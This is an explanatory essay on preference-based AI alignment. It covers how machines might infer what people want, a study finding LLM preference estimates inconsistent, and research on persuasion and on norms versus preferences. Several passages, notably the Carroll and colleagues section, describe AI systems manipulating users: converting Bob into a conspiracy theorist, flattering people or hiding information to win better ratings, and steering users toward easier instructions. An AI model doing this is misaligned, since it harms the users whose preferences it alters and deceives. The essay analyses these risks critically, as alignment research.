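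Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Many errors then become predictable, since habits reduce the need for planning and rushed decisions tend to be worse than considered ones. A machine could give more weight to what a person decides after some thought than to what they do on impulse outside a bakery.

Evidence about how someone reasons can also help show what they want. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house at poker that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think from his confidence that she will lose. Her move fits both goals. Someone who could follow her calculation could tell which goal she has by seeing whether she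 stays in when her estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. But they would first have to know which part of her brain represents that chance.

Asking Alice what she wants still requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it means assuming, usually reasonably, that she is trying to tell the truth. The impossibility result shows that a machine cannot learn preferences from observation alone, but not how well it could do with the assumptions people ordinarily make. People are much more likely to build a machine that mistakes a particular habit for a preference than one that treats people as wanting to be miserable.

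### Asking a language model what someone wants

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up many of the assumptions people share. Researchers have begun to build decision aids that rely on these shared assumptions. A person describes in ordinary words what she likes, a language model estimates how much she would pay for various things, and a program fits a utility function to the estimates and chooses for her.

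In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any utility function fits language models' estimates of a person's preferences. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of a customer's preferences about flights, apartments or hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the customer would pay for one item. Others presented two items with prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make her indifferent between them.

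Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $300 for a plain room and $380 for a room with a view. The rooms cost $250 and $300, so the plain room is worth $50 more to her than it costs and the room with a view $80 more. The price of the room with a view could therefore rise by $30 before she stopped preferring it. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much that price could rise, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

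Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and compared the average answers so that they would not mistake random variation for inconsistency. They tested nine combinations of product and customer. Five of the models were inconsistent in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B was inconsistent in four. The best-fitting dollar values typically differed from the models' answers by about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotel rooms. Depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons, much as people put a higher price on a long shot than on the bet they would choose.

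The study had no human answers for comparison, so it does not show which of a model's estimates was closer to what a real customer would want, or whether customers would have been more consistent than the model. It also assumed that an extra dollar matters equally to the customer whatever she buys. Even so, a program that uses such estimates to book hotels may choose a different hotel if its designer words a question differently.

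### Machines that change the preferences they serve

A machine that interacts with someone for months may change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving a person a different reward function for each possible state of mind and letting the machine's actions move her between states.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now values seeing each theory at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each at +100 as long as he keeps seeing them. Leaving the original Bob alone is worth 0. Suppose the system shows him ten theories.

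| Whose values count | Total for ten conspiracy theories |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |

A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it expects to make at least three recommendations. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. Training on human comparisons is closer to using Bob's final values, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a better rating by flattering people or hiding information from them.

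Using Bob's starting values protects him here, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes. The system would then keep him one, and draw him back if he began to lose interest. Following a person's starting values can also lead them into a life they would reject once they were living it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

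Making a system look less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that considered only its next recommendation would leave Bob alone, but it would favour clickbait, which attracts people now and loses their trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or is too cautious to be much use. One of the cautious ones lets a system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if the system had done nothing, which in Bob's case means it never acts.

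They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Suppose a patient's first physiotherapy session is miserable and worth −100 to him, but each later session is worth +100 once he has come to value the exercise. Most people would want an assistant to encourage him. We therefore can't distinguish help from manipulation using the numbers alone.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences. Designers would compare how those preferences develop with the system against how they would develop under some baseline, and cap the difference both at each step and in total. This would slow Bob's conversion, but also the patient's. Someone would also have to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that the right choice depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

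### Experiments on influence

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This difference appeared both among people who had initially preferred an AI and among those who had preferred a human.

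Much of this may be learning. People found the AI more supportive than they had expected, while those who had asked for a human and got one found the stranger less supportive than expected. Someone who wants comfort and finds a new source of it may have changed only her beliefs.

In a longer study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could choose both.) The researchers had assigned the topics of conversation at random:

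| Assigned topic | Would choose AI before | Would choose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

This pattern suggests that the content of the conversations caused the shift. However, 2,539 people had enrolled, and those who kept up the daily chats may have been unusually receptive. The researchers also relied on what people said they would choose, without tracking whom they turned to. People whose feelings the AI validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying if companies train their models on users' approval.

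Other studies separate the sources of influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour over 20 daily sessions, and found that the effects depended on both this strength and the length of exposure. For *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with AI came much more from repeated use than from personalisation, although people with personalised models did come to seek advice and share information differently.

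Some preferences seem stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had written in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old statement still reflected their preferences. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a fresh answer would be, because it is easy to agree with a general statement one wrote oneself.

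These experiments show that a few weeks of ordinary conversation can shift what people say they prefer, an effect that a system trained over long periods could exploit. None of them shows a system learning to change people because doing so earned it reward, which is the danger in Carroll's model.

### The four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better inference and limits on influence would still leave machines with the wrong target. They use the word "preferentist" for a cluster of four theses, and argue that most work on alignment assumes at least two of them:

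- Human behaviour is well described as the approximate maximisation of a utility function.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- A machine is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
- A machine is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to describing human behaviour in terms of preferences, both because people choose inconsistently and because a preference ranks one option above another without including the person's reasons. If a woman prefers one job to another, an observer who does not know whether she cares about honesty, security or the commute cannot tell what she would think of a third job. They propose modelling the steps that produce a preference. A person judges the options by several distinct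 values, weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

Expected utility theory has a similar gap, because it specifies how an agent should pursue its preferences but not which preferences are worth having. It is also a poor basis for designing an assistant that carries out many different tasks. An assistant that is rewarded for each instruction it completes, and maximises the total over time, has a reason to persuade its user to give easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that ranks outcomes within each task but has no preference between one series of tasks and another, much as Thornley's agents have no preference between longer and shorter histories.

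They argue that satisfying one person's preferences is a bad target because those preferences change, depend on context, and may include a wish to hurt someone. They add that training on human comparisons already aims at something else. Developers ask annotators which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and an annotator may mark down a cruel joke that she enjoyed. Her comparison is evidence about a standard for good answers, but gives little evidence about what she wants for herself.

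The usual argument for combining preferences rests on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If each person and the machine all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem does not specify the weights, and people's choices do not determine them either, because the scale of each person's utility function is arbitrary. Giving every annotator equal weight can also go wrong, because if most of them do not notice that a phrase demeans a minority, the system will learn to use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a company or government able to build a machine that serves all of humanity impartially would choose to do so.

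Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should admit when it is unsure what its user wants, avoid manipulating her, and refuse to help her harm others. If she cannot decide between nursing and making violins, it should help her understand the choice and leave the decision to her. They think people with very different values could agree on such standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

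### Idealised preferences and the source of norms

A defender of the preference-based approach can answer that many of these objections apply only to people's current preferences, and that the machine should instead satisfy their purified preferences, the ones they would have if they knew more and thought for longer. On reflection, the man outside the bakery would rather lose weight, and the annotators who missed the insult would object to it if someone explained it to them. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition" applies this idea to humanity as a whole.

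Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a better target when someone is mistaken about the facts, but deny that they help when a person's values change without any mistake, since neither her old values nor her new ones need be better informed. More information also may not settle how Joe should weigh cake against his health. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing one set of preferences as the correct one takes a moral judgement, which the machine cannot infer from the person. Informed preferences are also hard to identify in practice, because if behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants now, it cannot reveal what she would want under conditions that never arise.

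The defender's better reply is to ask where the norms come from, if not from people's preferences. People negotiating a rule for assistants express preferences between rules, and it is hard to see what authority a rule would have if nobody wanted it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues keep preferences as evidence of people's values, but think a norm gets its authority from fair agreement. Where there is no agreement, they suggest using the norms that people would agree to. But this has much the same weakness as idealised preferences, because someone has to work out the result of a negotiation that never took place.

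So the defender is right that preferences are still needed alongside norms, but the two approaches lead to different machines. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A machine that maximises the satisfaction of her preferences must estimate which wish counts for more. If its reward depends on how satisfied she is later, it also has an incentive to soothe her worries about her health.

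An assistant could instead follow a rule, such as reminding her of the earlier request, waiting an hour and then doing as she says. People's preferences would be among the reasons for adopting that rule, but people could read it, argue about it and change it, which is much harder to do with a utility function that a machine has estimated. No rule covers every request, so the assistant will still sometimes have to guess what she wants.
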